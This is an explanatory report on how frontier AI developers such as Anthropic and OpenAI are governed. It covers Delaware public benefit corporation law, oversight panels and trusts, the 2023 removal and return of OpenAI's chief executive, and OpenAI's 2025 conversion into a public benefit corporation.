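# Frontier AI developers as public benefit corporations, and the expert panels that oversee them

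## What a public benefit corporation is and what its directors owe

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must weigh that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, introduced the form in 2013. Two leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) now use this form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a PBC since its founding in 2021. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a charity in 2015 and moved its business into a PBC in October 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a PBC but later dropped the status.

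Some AI companies have also created a separate body to protect safety or the public mission, such as a committee of a parent charity, a trust that elects directors, or a panel of outside experts. The legal form determines what directors may consider when safety conflicts with revenue. The separate body is meant for cases where directors could legally put safety first but don't want to.

Nobody has much experience with public benefit corporations (PBCs) this large. Those already on the stock market include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq, 19 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest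 Wall Street IPO ever*.

### Whom directors serve

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. The company's legal form determines who they owe these duties to.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must run it for the benefit of its stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the wider public only so far as doing so also builds long-term value for stockholders, as the law firm Potter Anderson explained in *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The firm cites a 2010 case in which eBay, a minority stockholder in the classified-advertising site craigslist, sued the directors who controlled the site over takeover defenses they had adopted to preserve its non-commercial culture. The court held that directors who choose a for-profit form must act "to promote the value of the corporation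 for the benefit of its stockholders."

The duty constrains directors most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this in La Nación with Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. He argued that the offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Outside a sale, managers have more freedom than the doctrine suggests. Fried and Reiter (2026) observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard working paper, that managers of ordinary companies can get away with giving up profit for the public good if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional.

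A charitable nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve the purpose written in its founding documents, and they usually choose their own successors. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, compares this arrangement to a contract with the state, in which the organization gets tax exemption and other advantages and must stick to its stated mission in return. State attorneys general can sue to enforce this obligation.

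The limited liability company (LLC) is the most flexible of the four forms. Its members sign an operating agreement, and Delaware law lets that agreement expand, shrink or abolish the managers' fiduciary duties. OpenAI used this freedom for its for-profit arm, which it set up in 2019 as a limited partnership (which Delaware treats much the same way) and later made an LLC. The agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the duty to the charity's mission above "any obligation to generate a profit." Investors were also warned to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Fried and Reiter conclude that the people running the LLC appear to have been obligated only to the mission. The drawback of an LLC is that these duties last only as long as the agreement that sets them, and the agreement need not be public.

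### The Delaware statute

A public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between an ordinary corporation and a mission-first LLC. Delaware's corporate law sets out the rules for PBCs in a short subchapter, *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368).

Section 362 requires the charter to name one or more specific public benefits. It defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Reducing the danger from an AI model plainly qualifies. But the section does not require the founders to be precise. Anthropic's 2021 charter gave the benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions have "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's stated benefit is to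 ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity. A board could cite either benefit to justify holding a model back, or to justify releasing it early on the ground that humanity gains from having it.

The central provision, section 365, requires directors to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The section does not rank or weight these three. According to Fried and Reiter, the courts have not given specific guidance either.

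Most of section 365 protects directors from claims that they struck the balance badly. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve," a standard that is very easy to meet. The public has no claim, because directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the named benefit or the harm the company might do them.

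Owning stock does not by itself make a director "interested" in a balancing decision, unless it would also create a conflict in an ordinary corporation. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, held about 241 million shares, some of them as options, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price. Under the statute, a holding like that is not in itself a reason to doubt her judgment when she weighs profit against safety.

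Delaware companies' charters commonly say that directors will not personally pay damages for carelessness, though no charter can excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance properly counts as neither, as long as the director has no conflict of interest and the charter doesn't provide otherwise. Even a stockholder who won such a case would probably get a court order about the decision, but no money from the directors.

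Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, of how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore sets the objectives and standards and also assesses whether the company has succeeded. A charter or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication, or certification by an outsider, but section 366 does not.

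Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company's shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2% would be about $22 billion. Because Anthropic is listed, stockholders need only $2 million in shares, or 24,097 shares at the offer price.

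OpenAI has not listed, so stockholders need the full 2% to sue its directors. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI in October 2025, which made a 2% stake worth about $10 billion. Microsoft holds 27%, well above the threshold, but an employee with a few million dollars in stock would have to join with a great many colleagues to reach it. In effect, the investors best placed to sue are the ones who lose most when safety costs money. A listing would change this because $2 million of stock would then be enough, which a well-funded advocacy group could afford. The group would still face the standard in section 365, which is generous to directors.

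Delaware has also made the form much easier to adopt and to abandon. In 2013 a company needed the approval of 90% of each class of its stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. The legislature cut this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in July 2020, as Potter Anderson recounts. The 2020 amendments also ended a special right that let stockholders who opposed a company's conversion to a PBC have a court value their shares and take the cash. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020), fear of these payouts had often discouraged companies from converting. The amendments also made the protection against findings of bad faith automatic, where previously a company had to opt in through its charter.

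For anyone relying on the PBC form as a safeguard, the rules for leaving it matter more than the rules for adopting it. Unless the charter requires more, a majority of the voting stock can remove the public benefit. Section 363 bars a nonprofit without stockholders from merging with a PBC. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit of this kind, so it could not turn itself into a PBC by merging with one.

### A three-month delay under four legal forms

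Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its safety staff tell the board that three more months of work would reduce the chance of the model helping someone carry out a serious attack. The delay would cost $2 billion, or about 12% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tech Portal put at $16.96 billion. Suppose also that the victims would be strangers to the company, which expects never to pay for the harm through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

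| Legal form | May the board delay? | Must it? | Who can sue over the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable nonprofit | Yes, to serve its purpose | Yes, if release would defeat the purpose | State attorney general |
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Only with a link to long-term stockholder value | No | Stockholders |
| LLC with a mission-first agreement | Yes | Yes, if the mission requires it | Whoever has rights under the agreement |
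| Delaware PBC | Yes, for the public's sake | Almost never | Stockholders above the section 367 threshold |

Directors of an ordinary corporation have more freedom to delay a dangerous release than this example suggests. Such a release usually threatens the company too, through litigation, angry customers or new regulation, and courts rarely second-guess directors who make that connection in good faith. The example deliberately excludes any such threat. Directors who recorded that they were giving up $2 billion purely to protect strangers would be admitting to what the craigslist directors did, and the sacrifice would be large and explicit.

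For the charity, lost revenue matters only because it leaves less money for the mission. Its board could still decide against delay if it honestly believed that $2 billion of safety research would protect more people than three months of extra work on one model. But it has to justify the decision by the mission and can't cite anyone's return on investment. The directors of a mission-first LLC are in much the same position, except that their investors have agreed to it in advance. If the LLC belongs to a charity, as OpenAI's did, an attorney general can challenge the decision through the parent.

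Now suppose two boards of the same PBC receive the same memo from the safety staff. One delays the model, while the other discusses the memo for an afternoon and releases the model on schedule. Both decisions meet the legal test, because the directors are informed, they have no conflict, and a sensible person could approve either choice. A stockholder who complains about the $2 billion after the delay will therefore lose. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed its directors. The two lawyers were campaigning against OpenAI's proposed restructuring at the time, but the text of section 365 supports their claim.

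The second board would lose only if it did something much worse, such as releasing the model without reading the memo or running a grave risk for a trivial gain. A charter can be stricter than the statute, and OpenAI's is stricter on safety matters, where directors may consider only the mission.

The permission is still useful. Fried and Reiter think a PBC lets managers sacrifice profit in ways that are "substantial, salient, and ongoing", and Anthropic has used that freedom to warn investors. Its filing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, says it may make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought after reading that has little to complain about later. But the same law protects both boards, so it can't explain why one of them delayed. Explaining the delay requires looking at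 who the directors are and who else can overrule or replace them.

### What power a panel can hold

Companies use words like "council", "committee" and "trust" loosely, so a body's name is a poor guide to what it can do. Readers learn more from knowing what powers the body has and who can take them away.

The weakest power an expert council can have is to advise. It can tell the board that a model needs three more months, but the board can ignore it without consequence. Whoever set up the council, usually the chief executive or the board, can also disband it at any time, though they seldom need to.

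Inspecting and publishing is stronger, because it changes what outsiders know. An evaluator with access to the model and internal documents can tell customers, regulators and journalists that the company released a model against its own staff's warning, though it can't stop the release. The company normally controls this access and can end it or decline to renew it, unless a law or contract prevents that. It may also have a right to redact. But it can't withdraw a finding once it is published, so an evaluator's leverage depends heavily on whether the company sees the text before publication.

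A panel may also verify a fact on which a contract depends. For instance, two companies might agree that certain rights end once a technology reaches some threshold, and appoint experts to certify that it has. The panel's finding could move billions of dollars from one party to the other. The panel has no say over anything else, including whether the technology is safe to release. Because its power comes from the contract, the parties can remove that power by agreeing to amend the contract, without asking the panel or the public.

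The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's PBC, can block a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. That power bears directly on the $2 billion decision. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring, so OpenAI can't abolish it alone, though it could ask them to relent. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI sought changes to the agreement should its structure get in the way of a good stock-market valuation. A less visible way to weaken the committee would be to change its members, since a board committee depends on the board for them.

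An owner can defeat a board's blocking power even when that power looks permanent on paper. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee would lose its license. The next year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. In late 2025 the brand's new owner rewrote the bylaws to impose a retroactive term limit, which pushed out the chair and two other directors. The directors are contesting the change in court.

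The power to appoint directors is broader than a veto but slower to take effect. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the OpenAI PBC. The directors, not the body that appoints them, still decide about the three-month delay, and they owe the company and its stockholders the duties already described, with all the latitude those duties allow. An appointing body can pick people who care about safety and replace them if they turn out not to.

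The two companies differ most in who can undo the appointments. At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choice. At Anthropic, as Fried and Reiter described the arrangement in May 2026, a supermajority of stockholders can terminate the trust's power altogether. They approve of this "kill switch". In their view, guardians whom investors can't remove may go too far and hurt both investors and their own cause, as they think happened at Ben & Jerry's and in OpenAI's leadership crisis of 2023. They expect guardians to be careful if investors can remove them. Fried expects such guardians to push the company in a certain direction but back off when investors really object.

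That is a reasonable case for the investors, but it rests on three companies, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. It is also uncomfortable for everyone else, because guardians who back off whenever investors object strongly enough will be least useful when safety is most expensive. The switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little, a tradeoff that Fried and Reiter accept.

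### Telling constraint from decoration

Any company with a safety body can point to cautious decisions it has made. To find out whether the body influenced those decisions, one has to ask whether the company gave something up by making them, whether the body used its power, and whether the company would have decided otherwise without it.

A profit-seeking board also makes safe choices when they are cheap or good for business, so those choices don't show that a board gives weight to public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test emerges "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." The cost might be a postponed launch, a refused contract or a lost customer. A new policy document or a donation of spare computing time would not normally count as such a cost.

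An oversight body uses its power when it does something identifiable, such as vetoing a release, removing a director or publishing a damaging report over the company's objections. Holding meetings and receiving briefings don't count, though the body may need to do both before it can act.

The last part is the hardest to establish. Suppose the safety committee orders the three-month delay and the company loses its $2 billion. If the engineers had already told the chief executive that the model wouldn't be ready for three months, the order changed nothing. Good evidence that a body made a difference would be a launch plan that management had approved and the body then reversed, or testimony from people who wanted to launch. Weaker evidence would be that a rival without such a body released a similar model under similar conditions.

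An oversight body can influence a company without using its veto, because managers who expect a veto may never propose a risky release. A record with no vetoes therefore does not prove that the body is useless, but a body that managers do not fear would leave the same record. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from inside the company, such as an email or draft plan in which managers give up a profitable idea because they think the body would refuse it.

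## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the failed removal of its chief executive, 2019 to 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. The directors had more legal freedom to put safety first than directors of a public benefit corporation have, because they owed their duty to a mission and not to investors. Much of what is known about the episode comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Most of the people involved in the firing had testified by the time a jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

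### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. It hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to Altman's testimony as reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). In March 2019 the charity created a for-profit arm to raise the billions of dollars its leaders expected to spend on computing and staff. Investors and employees got a claim on the profits, but the nonprofit's board kept control through a company the nonprofit wholly owned.

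OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, so if that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would have received $500 million.

OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap on returns separately and expected lower caps in later rounds. The Fletcher School puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, or $100 billion. That figure is doubtful because Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

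A cap of 100 times the original investment has little effect on ordinary business decisions, because investors who haven't reached it gain from each extra dollar of profit just as any stockholder would. The cap was meant for an extreme outcome in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) created far more wealth than OpenAI owed its investors. In that case, most of the wealth would go to the charity. OpenAI dropped the caps in its October 2025 restructuring.

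Employees and investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm agreed by contract that its obligation to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, came ahead of profit, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A large purple box at the start of the paperwork stated this. The later operating agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and could put all of its cash into research without owing its investors anything. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the same agreement's warning that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

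OpenAI also restricted conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. The founders designed this structure to keep the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the mission, and in December 2024 OpenAI complained that it did so.

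### The firing and the return

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders made up only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

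In a 52-page memo written at the outside directors' request, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He confirmed at the trial that he had made these accusations, according to Newsday (2026). Much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

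The board announced the decision the next day, a Friday. Its statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. The statement gave no examples, and Altman testified that the directors wouldn't give him any either. He said he had warned them that announcing the news in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they had replied it was too late to stop.

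People began to resign over the weekend. Field and Lopatto (2026), in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, reported that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive, and that Toner thought this was worth considering among other difficult options. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, testified that the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. In a second statement, the board called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" but still gave no examples.

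Microsoft was by then OpenAI's main backer, with about $13 billion committed. It announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing days earlier, also signed.

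Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a deal to let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put that deal in doubt. Anyone hoping to sell had a reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the board's reasons for firing him.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. According to Lessin's *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*, the terms were that OpenAI would get a new board, which Altman would not join at first, and that an independent review would examine the old board's allegations. Toner and McCauley resigned and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

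### What the directors and the company say happened

Toner first gave her account at length in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

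This mattered so much because a part-time board has few ways, other than what management tells it, to find out whether a model is safe to release. McCauley had believed that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the structure worked only if management kept the directors informed. She testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

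Other witnesses supported parts of this account. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern about not hearing of the release in advance. Her closeness to Musk is a reason for some caution. Murati, who had no such tie, testified that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said her concerns were entirely management-related, which fits the company's version better than Toner's.

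Altman denies being dishonest and told the jury he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. He said he had held the startup fund only temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it.

OpenAI bases its account of the removal mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board commissioned in December 2023. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's original statement accurately described its reasons and that the cause was a breakdown of trust. It also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the lawyers also found that the old directors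 had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

WilmerHale found that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted, which is a different claim, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it isn't required to. The summary of the review omits what Altman did to lose the directors' trust, so outsiders can't judge whether they were right to stop trusting him.

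The finding about safety is also narrow. WilmerHale ruled out alarm about a particular product as the board's motive, but one allegation in Sutskever's memo was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go through the company's internal safety board. Directors can worry about whether they are being told the truth about safety reviews without believing that any one model is dangerous. Still, the board never tried to stop or delay a release, so the episode is poor evidence of what a mission-bound board would do when a specific launch looks unsafe.

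### Legal power and practical power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove the company's chief executive and failed. One reading is that the board had full legal power to make the decision, in that a court would have upheld it, but too little practical power to carry it through, because that depended on people who were free to leave.

The board's legal authority to remove its chief executive was fairly clear. Four of six votes were enough, no investor had to consent, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's board had hired, also found that the directors were within their rights.

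But Microsoft didn't need a vote to have power over OpenAI. Much of OpenAI's value was its staff's knowledge, and Microsoft could hire all of them. OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers. To reassure customers during the crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis found this "terrifying", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft worked even on directors who cared nothing for investors' returns, because many of the same people would have gone on building the same technology under Altman, inside an ordinary corporation with no profit cap and no nonprofit board above it. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible if destroying the company would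 stop the work, but it became much harder to defend once Microsoft had offered to continue it.

The other reading is that the board could have succeeded in removing Altman but handled it badly. WilmerHale found that the board acted on a compressed timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, and made no full inquiry. Toner confirmed at the trial that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people his memo cited, and admitted that much of his information was second-hand. He blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

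The directors had not secured Murati's support either, though their plan depended on her. By Toner's account, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but she also would not tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to it. Toner said that Murati kept watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

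The secrecy was partly defensible. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". With warning, Altman could have rallied staff and investors before the vote instead of after it. This explains why the board said nothing until Friday, but not why it still had no examples to offer on Sunday, when employees were deciding whom to believe.

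A better explanation of Altman's removal might not have been enough. The best evidence is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding his return, even though they had assembled the case against him and knew it in more detail than almost anyone. However, the signatories objected specifically to the board's process, and two senior people defending the decision in public might have kept a good part of the staff on the board's side. With better preparation, the board might well have kept enough people to survive, but it would still have needed the agreement of employees and Microsoft, who had no say under OpenAI's documents. Poor preparation made the revolt nearly unanimous, but the board had to give in because the staff had other jobs to go to.

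The attempt to remove Altman probably hurt the board's cause. Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it": Altman stayed, while the directors most concerned with safety and several leading researchers left. Fried draws the same lesson from Ben & Jerry's. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones, and that by the end of 2024 the company had moved to dissolve two teams that worked on long-term risks. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Campbell also saw OpenAI shift from research toward products during her years there.

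In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and three new outside directors joined from philanthropy, entertainment law and grocery delivery. OpenAI also created a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. The nonprofit's board kept its legal right to dismiss Altman.

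## OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have taken that right from the nonprofit. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and legal advocates who opposed the conversion, the charity would have owned shares in the PBC but had no more say over it than any other minority stockholder.

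### From a separate charity to a controlling one

OpenAI wanted the change mainly to raise money. According to The Fletcher School, investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a company with uncapped shares. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says many other potential investors had declined because they couldn't get ordinary equity. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. The debt condition is good evidence that investors wanted the caps removed, although OpenAI had helped create the deadline it was citing by agreeing to that condition.

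On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most contested part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and later hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to assess the deal. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) states that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

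Control over appointments did not settle what duties the new directors would have. OpenAI told Bonta that they would have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC's directors. In a letter that same month, Not For Private Gain objected that this was weaker than the old arrangement, because the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation changed the default.

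Negotiations went on until the autumn. In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board, calling deaths linked to ChatGPT "unacceptable". OpenAI had some leverage too. Its executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Obsolete cites. Altman, however, said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Bonta's office reached its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. The first commitment in the California agreement is to keep both headquarters in the state.

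### Who owns the company, and why Microsoft had to agree

When the conversion closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases the further the price is above that mark, but OpenAI has not said how many the Foundation would receive.

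Obsolete reported that Microsoft could have blocked the deal. This was likely because Microsoft held a capped claim on the old company's profits, plus contractual rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to exchange that claim for shares or rewrite those contracts.

Microsoft received favorable terms for agreeing to the restructuring. Its stake was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the old contract, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models through 2032, including AGI models, and an expert panel has to verify any declaration of AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing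 power.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake determines its share of OpenAI's financial success, but its power to choose directors comes from Class N stock, a separate class that only it holds. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and the Fletcher School confuse the two kinds of stock when they treat the 26% stake as if the nonprofit had given up about three-quarters of its control.

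### What the restructuring agreements require

The two restructuring agreements largely match. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but its power to remove them is not described as "sole" because other stockholders can also remove a limited number.

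The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for six actions:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- amending the article of its charter that states its mission
- selling the company or material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating or issuing other stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

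These approvals protect the Foundation's position and the wording of the mission, but they don't cover daily business. The PBC can set prices, sign a defense contract, lobby against a bill or replace its chief executive without written approval. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can, however, halt a model's release. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly in 2023, but the Foundation would now have to persuade the PBC's directors to dismiss him, or replace them.

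Four decisions also require 21 days' written notice to California's attorney general before the Foundation consents: a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut to the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the Foundation for them. The notice period gives the attorney general no veto, so it mainly provides time to object or prepare a lawsuit.

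The PBC's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, but the PBC's directors owe that mission a weaker duty on matters other than safety and security. The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

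Another condition bars Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs the SSC, from being a PBC director. California's text also required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He observes PBC board meetings without a vote.

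Christiano was a new director. Read strictly, the word "current" might have required an existing director to give up a PBC seat, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards more. Delaware's version requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

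### The safety-only clause

The most unusual term, in paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, says the PBC's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A PBC's directors normally balance three interests, but on these issues they may consider only the public benefit. They may consider customers, employees and possible victims only as part of the humanity that AGI is supposed to benefit.

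The memorandum ties the clause to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a corporation's business except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI relies on the charter exception. Its charter leaves the board in charge but narrows what directors may consider on one subject. A board policy to the same effect would be much weaker, since the directors could rewrite it at their next meeting. A charter change that weakened the Foundation's position would need the Foundation's consent.

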